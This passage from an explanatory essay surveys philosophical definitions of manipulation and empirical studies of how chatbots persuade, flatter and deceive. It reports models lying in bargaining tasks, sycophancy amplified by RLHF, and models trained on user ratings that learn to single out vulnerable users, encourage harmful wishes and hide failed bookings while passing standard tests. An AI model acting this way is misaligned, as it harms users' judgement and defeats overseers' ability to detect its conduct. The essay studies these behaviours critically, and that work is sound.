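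Klenk links this to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Klenk considers manipulation the wider category. An estate agent who bakes cookies asserts nothing, but is just as indifferent to whether the smell gives buyers a reason to buy. Klenk suggests that generative models look like natural bullshitters because they produce plausible text without regard for truth.

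The comparison may be too broad, since Klenk admits it risks classifying every generative system as necessarily manipulative. That would not help anyone separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

I think the account has more room here than this worry suggests, because it also requires a goal.

A base model that only predicts text does not have the function of affecting its readers, so it does not manipulate them, however indifferent it is to good reasons. Post-training for approval gives a model something like that function. But developers also reward accuracy and relevance, so an interest in good reasons explains part of what the assistant writes. The reply may include the figures about demand for bookkeepers partly because raters like relevant facts, but the line about courage is much harder to explain that way.

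Klenk tentatively suggests comparing what the system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons. In the job example, a response with that aim would include the closure rates and probably leave out the talk of growth and fear. The difference could be a sign of either indifference or incompetence, since an adviser trying hard to give good reasons may still forget an important one.

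Good manners are a harder problem for the account. The job candidate in a good suit wears it for its effect on the panel, not to reveal reasons for hiring him, so he seems to meet the indifference criterion too. Perhaps a panel that expects suits learns something from one, such as that the candidate takes the job seriously. If not, the account needs another condition, such as that the influence makes the other person's judgement worse.

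### Behaviour that exists because it works

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson have proposed an account that includes such a condition and does not require intentions. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short version of their argument, describes an imaginary engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows American users of all kinds extreme right-wing videos urging insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some users like the videos, and others find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer did not expect this, so it would be odd to say that the engineer manipulated anyone.

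If we drop intention and define manipulation as influence that bypasses rational decision-making, the definition covers far too much. A streak of mud can frighten a superstitious walker without manipulating her. In the Cardiff post's human example, Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him.

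Pepp and her co-authors therefore add that the behaviour must occur partly because it tends to have this kind of influence. The algorithm shows extremist videos because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. But frightening people isn't why the mud is there, and Daniel's reaction isn't why the stranger's face looks as it does. Like the mud, a moth with eye-like markings may cause fright, but the moth plausibly has its markings because they startled birds that would otherwise have eaten its ancestors.

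The pills could be blue because of what the colour does to buyers' judgement without anyone knowing it. This would happen if software had tried several colours and kept the one that sold best, even if nobody at the company had ever thought about colour.

Training can put a chatbot's habits in the same position. Reinforcement learning strengthens the tendencies that led to highly rated answers. Suppose raters gave higher marks to replies that opened with a compliment because the compliment made them less critical of what came next. The trained model would then give compliments partly because they make people less critical. This could happen without anyone at the developer wanting or noticing it, and without the model having any idea what a compliment does.

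Whether a habit meets the condition depends on its history, which can be unclear. Carroll and colleagues note that models can learn manipulation by imitating text, since novels and much else on the internet contain examples of it. If a model flatters people only because advice columns do, the habit would have appeared whether or not flattery works on anybody. But the columnists may flatter readers because it works, in which case the effect on people is still indirectly part of the explanation.

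In the job example, it is easier to say that the reply manipulates the woman into liking the answer than into quitting, because winning her approval is different from getting her to resign. The two would be linked if raters preferred bold recommendations because such advice made them disregard their doubts. The reply would then recommend resigning partly because of how such advice affects people's judgement about the decision itself.

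### Judging by the effect

Tarsney's definitions depend only on what happens to the listener, not on the influencer's mind or the history of the behaviour. Tarsney compares the listener as she is with how she would be in "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has been shown all the relevant public information and had enough time to think about it. She need not reason well or draw the right conclusions. Tarsney keeps the conditions this modest so that researchers could put people in them, or come close.

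A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions, and manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse in those conditions. Her informed self, the person she would be in those conditions, advises her actual self, and this advice can differ from what the informed self would do. For example, the payroll worker's informed self might tell her to spend a month collecting figures before deciding, even though the informed self already has the figures and wouldn't need to collect them.

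Suppose a man finds a damp patch on his ceiling and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is only condensation. If he read everything publicly available and thought it over, he would say 60%. A chatbot tells him not to worry, and he ends up at 90%. The reply moved him in the right direction, but his error, measured against his informed estimate, has grown from 10 percentage points to 30. In general, a reply increases someone's error if it moves them away from their informed estimate, or past it by more than the original gap. In this case, the error grows if he ends up below 50% or above 70%.

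Tarsney also mentions Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Measured from the informed belief, with natural logarithms, the divergence rises from about 0.02 to 0.31. It grows roughly fifteenfold while the error in percentage points only triples, because the measure increases steeply as a belief approaches unwarranted certainty.

The jump to 90% makes the reply deceptive in Tarsney's sense. The reply is also manipulative if it moves the man to an option that his informed self would regard as worse. Suppose he would have called a roofer but now decides to wait. If his informed self would consider a 40% chance of a leak well worth the price of a visit, the reply is manipulative. If a visit is so expensive that he would prefer to wait even with a 40% chance of a leak, the reply has deceived him about the damp without manipulating his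 choice.

Tarsney thinks influence can be manipulative without being hidden, since advertisements can manipulate people who know what advertisements are for. He also thinks it doesn't matter whether a chatbot has intentions, because a system that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous regardless of what is going on inside it.

The definition is far from the ordinary meaning of "manipulation". It counts a misprinted railway timetable as manipulative, because the misprint tends to make people miss their trains, which nobody would endorse on reflection. It also excludes Irving's manipulation of Tonya to keep her from returning to an abusive partner, if staying away is what she would choose when fully informed. Tarsney is explicitly willing to include behaviour that we would not call deceptive or manipulative in people, so would probably accept some of this.

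In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger argues that behavioural definitions of this kind don't match what people ordinarily mean by strategic deception or how researchers in the field use the term. Berger also argues that they group fairly simple cases with those that could lead to large-scale harm, and give researchers little idea of what to look for inside a model. Berger instead attributes belief-like and desire-like states to a system according to the role they play in guiding its behaviour, a standard loose enough that even a thermostat has very simple ones. A system strategically deceives someone if it causes a false belief that it takes to be false, wants the person to have that belief, and takes its behaviour to cause it.

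Berger's criticism is about deception, but most of it also applies to Tarsney's definition of manipulation, which has the same structure. How much the criticism matters depends on what the definition is for. Someone worried about a model that schemes against its overseers needs to tell scheming from clumsiness. Someone studying everyday advice is interested in the comparatively simple cases, and a definition that left them out would miss the problem. Under Berger's definition, the chatbot would have strategically deceived the payroll worker only if it believed her prospects were poor and wanted her to think otherwise, and nothing in the example suggests that.

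### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues set out four things a definition of manipulation might include and explain the problems with each, but they do not defend a single definition.

An incentive exists when a behaviour increases a system's reward in training. Researchers can look for an incentive to manipulate by drawing a diagram of what affects what and checking whether a path leads from the system's actions to its reward through a person's beliefs or feelings. Such a path is easy to draw for a chatbot trained on human ratings. But an incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since a model with random weights could in principle produce manipulative text by chance.

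Requiring intent would keep accidental influence from counting as manipulation, but researchers don't agree on how to measure intent in a machine. Without that requirement, a definition can include accidents. During training, a system may try actions more or less at random as it learns which ones earn a reward. If one of them happens to influence someone covertly and harmfully, the influence is accidental, even though there was an incentive for it. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counts this as manipulation is somewhat too lax.

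They are more confident about covertness, which they consider a likely prerequisite for manipulation. In their view, people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. This division seems too neat. A customer worn down by a tedious cancellation process knows what is happening and does not assent, but "coerced" is a strong word for someone who could still cancel with another hour's effort.

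Harm is the hardest of the four to define without taking sides. One could compare a person's views with those they would have developed without the system, but those might have been more polarised, and it isn't obvious why they should be the standard. Condemning all intentional influence, harmful or not, would be no better. It would condemn software that chooses the order of maths exercises, even though such software is useless unless it changes what pupils believe about maths.

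Tarsney reports that, under Carroll and colleagues' working definition, a system manipulates if it acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The "as if" is meant to avoid attributing real intentions to the system. Tarsney objects that most of the same difficulties return, because a model may consistently push people in one direction even if its behaviour doesn't amount to pursuing any coherent goal. A chatbot that favours bold career moves fits this description.

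### Verdicts on the job reply

It may help to separate acting manipulatively from being manipulated. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, an earlier chapter by Klenk, argues that each needs its own account, and that people are manipulated when an injustice explains their behaviour in the relevant way. Technology can enable injustice, so on this view people can be manipulated through it even if no one acted manipulatively. The view is attractive for cases with no culprit, but it is hard to apply to the payroll worker because we would first have to decide whether a lopsided answer does her an injustice.

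Pepp and her co-authors' condition seems the most promising for unwitting manipulation by chatbots. It excludes misprints and mud without requiring the manipulator to have a mind, and it directs attention to training, which developers can change. Its weakness is that outsiders can rarely check why a model has a given habit. Tarsney's definition doesn't depend on why the model has the habit, so it may be a more practical standard for products, even if it stretches the word "manipulation".

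The table is based on the assumption that training preserved the compliment and the bold recommendation because raters liked them. If the model had merely copied both from its training text, there would be much less basis for applying the indifference account and the selection condition, but the verdict under semi-ideal conditions would stay the same.

| Account | What manipulation requires | Verdict on the job reply |
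|---|---|---|
| Intent with recklessness | Someone has an aim for the person and is reckless about the means | No. Nobody had an aim for her. |
| Mistake Account | Someone attempts to induce a mistake | No. She may have made a mistake, but nobody tried to cause it. |
| Hidden influence | She is unaware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it | Partly. The flattery is visible and the omission is not. The full definition also requires intent, so its verdict is no. |
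| Bypassed reason | The influence goes around her rational deliberation | Doubtful. She can still deliberate, though with worse material. |
| Combined criteria | Her response benefits the system and results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure | Yes if the response is her approval, no if it is her resignation. |
| Cluster concept | The influence sufficiently resembles clear cases of operating a person like a mechanism | To some degree. It plays on insecurity and lacks transparency, but no one intended it. |
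| Indifference account | The influence has a goal, and the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the means | Yes for the compliment, less clearly for the figures. |
| Selection condition | The behaviour bypasses rational decision-making and occurs partly because it does so | Yes for winning her approval. For the resignation, only if raters liked bold advice because it swept their doubts aside. |
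| Semi-ideal conditions | The reply tends to move her towards a choice she would reject if informed | Yes if she would have stayed after seeing the closure rates, whatever produced the reply. |
| "As if" pursuing an incentive | The system acts as if it were changing her intentionally and covertly | Uncertain. One reply can't show a consistent pattern. |

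## How do models persuade when nobody asks them to?

The reply to the payroll worker is fictional. The most direct evidence of how real chatbots write comes from *Spontaneous Persuasion*, the audit by Nalin Poungpeth, Nicholas Clark and Tanu Mitra. Its title is their term for the persuasive techniques a model uses without being told to persuade.

### An audit of everyday conversations

The researchers took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, simple explanations, politics and mental health, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. One question was whether a service for gaining followers could get a YouTube channel suspended, and another was whether anyone else puts off sleep to enjoy the quiet at night. A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting, correcting the chatbot or telling an anecdote. The chatbots were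 Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, all now more than a year old. Each combination of question, style and chatbot ran once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to persuade, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each reply with up to three techniques from a list of 40. Under the neutral instruction, 7,654 of 7,657 model replies contained at least one. For comparison, the researchers labelled 372 of the top human comments under the same Reddit posts, and 63.4% contained at least one. The table shows three of the techniques. Framing means presenting a matter in a particular light. A prompt to reflect might be a question about why someone wants to quit smoking now. I calculated the rounded figures from the differences the researchers report.

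| Technique | Models by default | Models told to persuade | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 34.3% | about 53% | about 5% |
| Prompt to reflect | about 21% | 3.7% | about 3% |

The Reddit commenters relied more on negative emotion and the experience of ordinary people than the models did. They also made a few threats, which the models never did. Compliments were about equally common in both groups.

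The models' replies varied greatly with the subject of the conversation. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall, and affirmation and compliments were also more common in those replies. The user's style had much less effect, although compliments rose by 16.4 percentage points when the user told an anecdote.

The models also differed. Compared with the average for all five, Claude Sonnet 4 made more logical appeals (by 9.2 points) and cited evidence more often (by 8.0), while GPT-5 used more framing (by 8.3). Qwen3 appealed more to positive emotions (by 11.1 points) and affirmed users more (by 7.3). Gemini 2.5 Flash used reciprocity and asked users to reflect unusually often. The researchers infer that these tendencies come from developers' choices in training and are not inevitable in language models, which seems right. The differences mean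 that someone in a low mood would get noticeably more validation from Qwen3 than from Claude Sonnet 4.

When instructed to persuade, the models prompted users to reflect less often, which is the most important change for the norms of good influence. By default, they did this in about one reply in five. With the instruction to persuade, they did it about as rarely as Reddit commenters do. A chatbot with a neutral instruction therefore seems to leave people more room to deliberate.

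The size of that drop is less certain. The persuasive instruction also told the model that it was an expert in simplifying complex information, a role that might lead it to ask fewer questions anyway. Gemini could name only three techniques per reply, so it may also have left out some reflective questions because the replies used more framing.

### What the labels leave out

Persuasive techniques appeared in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, but the list of techniques includes giving reasons. One worked example that the researchers gave Gemini explains that nicotine patches deliver a lower dose without the harmful chemicals in cigarettes, and its correct label is "logical appeal". Any decent pharmacist would say the same thing, and the norms of good influence require this kind of explanation. A reply with no techniques would have to avoid reasons, figures and encouragement, and it is hard to imagine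 such a reply being useful. I would therefore put little weight on the near-universal rate and more on the differences between topics, models and instructions.

The labels are also noisy. Two human experts labelled 53 model replies to check the method. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.847 when all decisions were pooled but only 0.597 when every technique counted equally, so they agreed less on some of the rarer techniques. Only 58.3% of the techniques Gemini named matched a label from at least one expert.

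The comparison with Reddit also has problems. Model replies tend to be long, and a longer text is more likely to contain at least one technique. For this reason, Dönmez and Falenska corrected for length in their own comparison of models with Reddit users. Reddit commenters also may not be trying to answer a question. One of the political questions began as a headline about demands for Jared Kushner to resign, and readers who react to a headline are mostly talking to each other.

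The audit also had no real users. The researchers asked each model to write the next thing "AI" would say in a transcript, which is probably close to how it would answer a person but not quite the same task. Nobody read the replies to make a decision, so the audit can't show that any technique worked. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measures the manipulative cues in a model's text separately from their impact on people.

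### Sorting the habits by norm

Whether a technique breaches a norm depends on how the model uses it. Logical appeals, relevant evidence and prompts to reflect are acceptable when the content is true, and they make up a large share of the techniques found in the audit. Ordinary courtesy is also acceptable, as is encouragement for someone who has already made up her mind. Five other habits need more care.

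| Habit | Norm at risk | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided framing | Reasons in proportion | The reply also gives the other side its due, or there is no serious other side |
| Selective statistics | True and relevant reasons, in proportion | The figures bear on the question and the reply includes those that point the other way |
| Unearned confidence | Confidence that matches the evidence | The evidence is strong and the model knows enough about the person |
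| Flattery | Not exploiting weakness | The praise is deserved and doesn't stand in for a reason |
| False closeness | Openness, and not exploiting weakness | The model is friendly without implying feelings or a bond |

Framing was common, but much of it may be harmless. In one worked example, Gemini tells a smoker the good news is that quitting can greatly reduce the risk. The wording is cheerful, but the claim is true and relevant, and few people would also want to hear arguments for smoking. The payroll worker's question has good reasons on both sides, so the talk of growth and fear is harder to excuse.

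"Unwitting Manipulation by Generative AI" opens with an example of how a chatbot can cite figures that don't help answer the question. A student with depression is struggling to finish assignments and asks what to do. The chatbot advises contacting the university, and adds that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode and that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40%. The first figure may help the student feel less alone. The second has no obvious bearing on what the student should do, but it makes the advice sound better supported. Citing it is at most a minor breach of the norm about relevance.

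A list of persuasion techniques is bad at catching the most serious fault in the reply to the payroll worker, the omission of the closure rates, because a labeller can only label what the reply says. Gemini would probably label the satisfaction surveys as evidence-based persuasion, and it would give the same label to a balanced reply that included the closure rates. Unearned confidence is almost as hard to find this way, because a labeller would have to know how strong the evidence is and what the model knows about the user.

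Flattery and closeness are easier to detect in the text. Models and Reddit commenters complimented people at similar rates, which is mildly reassuring, but we can't tell from the rate whether the praise was deserved or what effect it had. "Most people never find the courage even to ask" and "that's a clear question" each count as one compliment, but only the first gives the woman a reason to feel cowardly if she stays in her job.

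The mental health replies are the hardest to judge. Encouragement is often what a good friend would offer, and answering distress with a list of studies would be unpleasant. But the researchers worry that so much affirmation could validate harmful beliefs, put people off professional help or make them rely on the chatbot. Whether a reply does any of this depends on what it encourages, since telling someone they can get through the week is very different from telling them their family is against them.

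### Questions written to provoke

Another way to study these habits is to write prompts that are likely to elicit them. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for six "dark patterns", using 660 prompts. The models received no instruction to manipulate anyone, so the test is closer to default behaviour than a sales script would be. But because the prompts were written to elicit each pattern, the rates measure how readily models produce the patterns when prompted this way, not how often the patterns occur in ordinary use.

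On average, the models showed the pattern being tested for 48% of the time. The most common pattern was "sneaking" (79%), in which a model changes the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. "User retention" (77%), the pattern most similar to false closeness, covers attempts to create a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is. The average also includes "harmful generation", such as writing misinformation for a user who wants it. This doesn't manipulate that user, but excluding the category would lower the average only to about 47%.

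Sycophancy was the least common pattern, at 13%, but Kran and colleagues defined it narrowly, as dishonesty that reinforces a user's echo chamber. One example is encouraging climate scepticism in someone who mentions reading sceptical articles. Praising a woman's courage in asking about a career change would probably not count.

*DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, extended the test to ten categories and nearly 40 models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used new prompts in Chinese and English, and the average fell to between 28% and 29%. The drop doesn't by itself show that models had improved much, because the categories and prompts had also changed.

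But scores also fell for the models that appear in both tests. Llama 3 70B went from 61% on the original test to about 31% on the new one, and GPT-4o went from 55% to about 21%. Llama's weights are public and don't change, so the model itself can't have improved between the tests. Much of the overall fall must come from the different prompts, categories and judging.

User retention was still high, at 72% in Chinese and 75% in English. Even Claude Opus 4 in its thinking mode, which had the lowest overall rate, showed it in about 41% of English replies. The models often acted like a friend but rarely presented themselves as people, with rates of 2% to 4%. Acting like a friend is harder to object to than lying about having feelings, but it could still mislead someone about what the chatbot is.

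The new test also covers "asymmetry abuse," in which a model exploits a user's admitted lack of knowledge to recommend something that serves the developer or a third party. It appeared in 17.8% of replies. Someone who says she knows nothing about running a business would be an obvious target, although no third party stands to gain in the job example.

More recent models still have trouble under pressure. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models in 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations, using teenage and adult characters. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for good conduct, but avoided the harm in only 53.1% of the tests for bad conduct. In the conversations that human experts reviewed, the majority of experts agreed with the automated judge 83.3% of the time.

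This does not mean that current models manipulate people in almost half of their conversations, because the 809 measures also cover matters such as privacy, physical safety and legal rights, and the simulated users had adversarial as well as ordinary goals. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also ask where appropriate affirmation ends and harmful flattery begins, and experts may well disagree. Still, their results suggest that the problem persists in newer models.

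### Models with something to win

In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) make the clearest comparison between default and prompted behaviour. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write conversations between a user and a chatbot. The chatbot was meant to be helpful, to be persuasive, or to use a particular manipulative tactic, such as guilt-tripping or peer pressure, from Noggle's encyclopedia entry. Seven paid annotators then judged whether the chatbot was manipulative.

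They saw manipulation in 10% of the helpful conversations, 75% of the persuasive ones and 84% of those with an explicit tactic. Asking for persuasion produced nearly as much apparent manipulation as asking for manipulation. A company that gives its sales assistant a one-line instruction to be persuasive could therefore end up with guilt trips that nobody there wanted. That would also be unwitting manipulation, but it differs from the payroll worker's case, where the deployer asked only for a helpful assistant.

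The annotators found gaslighting in 56% of the persuasive conversations, but this figure is unreliable because they often disagreed about what counted as gaslighting. They agreed much better on whether a conversation was manipulative. *Spontaneous Persuasion* found persuasion in nearly all conversations, while the annotators here judged 10% of the helpful conversations manipulative. This suggests that most spontaneous persuasion doesn't strike readers as manipulative. However, the two studies used different models, and an annotator can easily miss a fact that the chatbot left out.

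Dönmez and Falenska used Habermas's theory to examine forum replies that models had also been prompted to make persuasive. The prompts for GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B included the sentence "You have one chance to change my view." Software then estimated which social purposes each argument served, such as conveying knowledge or offering support. The odds that a model's argument expressed support were about six and a half times as high as for human comments that had changed the poster's mind, and the odds that it conveyed knowledge were 47% lower.

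This seems to contradict the audit, in which models used logic and evidence more than people did. The results may differ because the studies compared models with different kinds of human writing. Comments that win over an opponent on a debating forum are probably better informed than popular comments on an ordinary Reddit post. The models were also much older, and the two studies used different labels. Together, the studies don't support a simple division in which people persuade with feeling and models with facts.

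The same study included a small test in which human judges compared 100 pairs of arguments. In 83% of cases, they thought GPT-3.5's argument was more likely to change the poster's mind than the successful human comment. But the judges were guessing how someone else would react, so the result mainly shows which arguments they expected to convince the poster.

*CogManip* tests behaviour even further from the default. It told each of 13 models that it was a "dialogue-guiding AI", then gave it a hidden target and a description of the user's vulnerabilities. It told the judge, another language model, not to give zeros lightly, and to count even one extra sentence of empathy if the model had planned it as a tactic. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. These scores are some evidence of how models behave when a deployer gives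 them a hidden goal, but very little evidence of how a chatbot behaves without one. The judge's scores also correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.46).

A smaller experiment in the same study is more relevant to default behaviour. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity, completeness and the user's autonomy first, its scores on a ten-point scale fell by 1.41 points for encouraging dependence and 1.03 for emotional blackmail. The simulated users also kept more of their own judgement. For GPT-5.4, neither this instruction nor a harmful one much changed how well users resisted.

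"Strategic sandbagging" means pretending to be neutral while steering the user. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher on it after being told to be objective, and across all the models, simulated users resisted influence better where this score was higher. The most likely explanation is that the judge sometimes mistook real neutrality for sandbagging. If so, training a model to lower its score could penalise balanced answers.

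*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, by Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, tested how instructions affect six newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in strategic tasks such as bargaining and sales. In the bargaining task, a model received a larger share the more it claimed to value the goods, and there was no penalty for lying. None of the models lied when the instructions banned manipulation. Under minimal instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 lied 6% of the time, GPT-5.5 41% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 47%.

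These models had something to gain from lying, unlike a chatbot answering a question about careers. Good behaviour also didn't carry over well between tasks. When the instructions permitted manipulation, the model that manipulated most in debates did so least in sales, and the average correlation between the models' rankings on different tasks was only 0.055. With six models, such correlations are very imprecise. Still, a model's honesty when bargaining is poor evidence that it would tell the payroll worker how many new firms close.

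## How can training on human approval teach a model to manipulate?

A chatbot can learn to flatter even if no one at its developer wants it to. If people comparing answers choose the flattering one even somewhat more often than its quality warrants, training will make such answers more common.

A base model learns from human text, including sales letters, advice columns, motivational speeches and family quarrels, so it can produce a flattering reply to the payroll worker as well as a balanced one. In post-training, raters choose between such replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training makes the replies it scores highly more common.

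Training uses raters' approval as a measure of quality, which works well as long as bad answers also look bad. Most raters will mark down a reply that is rude, rambling or plainly wrong. But approval is a less reliable measure when an answer pleases people for reasons unrelated to its merits, or when its faults are hard to see. A rater who doesn't know how many new firms close won't notice that the reply left this out, and may find a reply full of questions about savings a bit dull by comparison.

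### From a preference to a habit

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), the probability P that a rater prefers A is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability P that raters prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards, and it is 50% when the rewards are equal. The gap is ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. If raters prefer a flattering answer to a balanced one 60% of the time, the odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, so the reward gap is ln(1.5), about 0.405.

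The assistant then trains for high reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. A number called β sets the strength of that penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard result for the best trade-off between the two (their β is the inverse of the one here):

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. A large β keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, and as β shrinks, the reward increasingly determines what the model does.

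Suppose the model has only these two answers and starts out giving the flattering one 20% of the time. The odds of flattery are then 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Training multiplies those odds by exp(0.405 / β), or 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.5 squared, or 2.25, and the model ends up giving the flattering answer about 36% of the time. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the model gives the flattering answer about 94% of the time.

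Raters who split 60 to 40 can therefore produce a model that flatters almost every time, leaving the 40% who preferred the balanced answer with very little influence on what users see. A rare habit can also become common, since at β = 0.1 an answer that started at 1% would reach about 37%. But an answer that starts at exactly zero stays there, because this kind of training multiplies probabilities the model already has, so it matters how much flattery the model picked up from human text.

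Real training only approximates this optimum, so the actual shares would not match these exactly. The same formula applies when raters favor the balanced answer. If they preferred it 60% of the time, training with β = 0.1 would cut the flattering answer's share from 20% to less than half a percent.

The increase in flattering answers is a fault only if raters preferred them for bad reasons. Perhaps the praise was deserved, or the flattering answer was also clearer. But if raters preferred it because the compliment made them less critical, the habit meets the selection condition that Pepp and her co-authors proposed for manipulation. The reward model learns that 60% of raters preferred the flattering answer, but not whether their reasons were good.

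### When agreement earns a higher reward

With only two possible answers, training always makes the one that raters prefer more likely. Real questions have many possible answers. Shapira and colleagues analyze this case for users who hold a false belief, comparing answers that agree with the belief to answers that correct it. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(reward / β) than its correcting ones. If training is gentle, the condition is simply that agreeing answers have a higher average reward.

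Training can make agreement rarer even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose a model has ten equally likely ways of agreeing with the user and one way of correcting them. Nine of the agreeing answers beat the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win about 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is about 0.09 lower than the correction's, because the tenth answer's very low reward outweighs the slightly higher rewards of the other nine. Very gentle training would therefore make agreement slightly rarer, while stronger training would make it more common, because the model would almost stop giving the tenth answer and would give the other nine more often.

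To measure how often agreement gets a higher reward than correction, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

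They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the rest. On most of these factual questions the reward favoured the truth, so training on approval doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. The reward could easily do worse on a question like the payroll worker's, which has no answer key.

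Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may also share the user's mistake and take a correction for an error. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, although they didn't test this. Chatbot users do both when they press a thumbs-up button.

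### Raters who can't check the answer

Raters may also approve of a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that training on approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes this problem worse. They gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. Training rarely made the models more accurate, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs. The trained models sometimes defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

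Much of this evidence now looks doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that, in 86–88% of cases, the model did not have enough text to work out the right answer. The reward model that scored its arguments was never given the passage, so it could reward them only for sounding right.

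Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated one of the experiments with the full passages and a newer model, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead. But they argue that the original experiment gives little evidence of how often ordinary training leads models to act on that incentive.

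The corrected experiment also suggests when approval is a reasonable stand-in for quality. If whoever scores the answer has the passage, a correct answer is likely to score well. A rater judging the reply to the payroll worker has no such passage, and nobody can look up whether her business would have survived.

### Learning from users

A developer can also train a model on feedback from its users. This feedback is cheap and plentiful, and users know what they wanted from the conversation. But the model is also influencing these users, and it can often infer a lot about them from what they write.

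Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, over several rounds on positive and negative ratings. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings in four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
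|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs again | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | The user takes the step and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks and push the user towards it |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

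At the start, the model behaved well except in some of its advice on risky steps. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although nobody had told the model to manipulate anyone. Its answers varied slightly at random, and training reinforced whichever ones users rated highly.

In the therapy-style setting, Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users give good ratings to good advice. The rest were "gameable", meaning they rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from what it knew about them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who read a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect it either, because the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on them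 as it had before training.

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy-style setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. One of the several versions tested gave GPT-4o-mini a written set of principles. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter didn't remove this subtler steering, which still earned good ratings.

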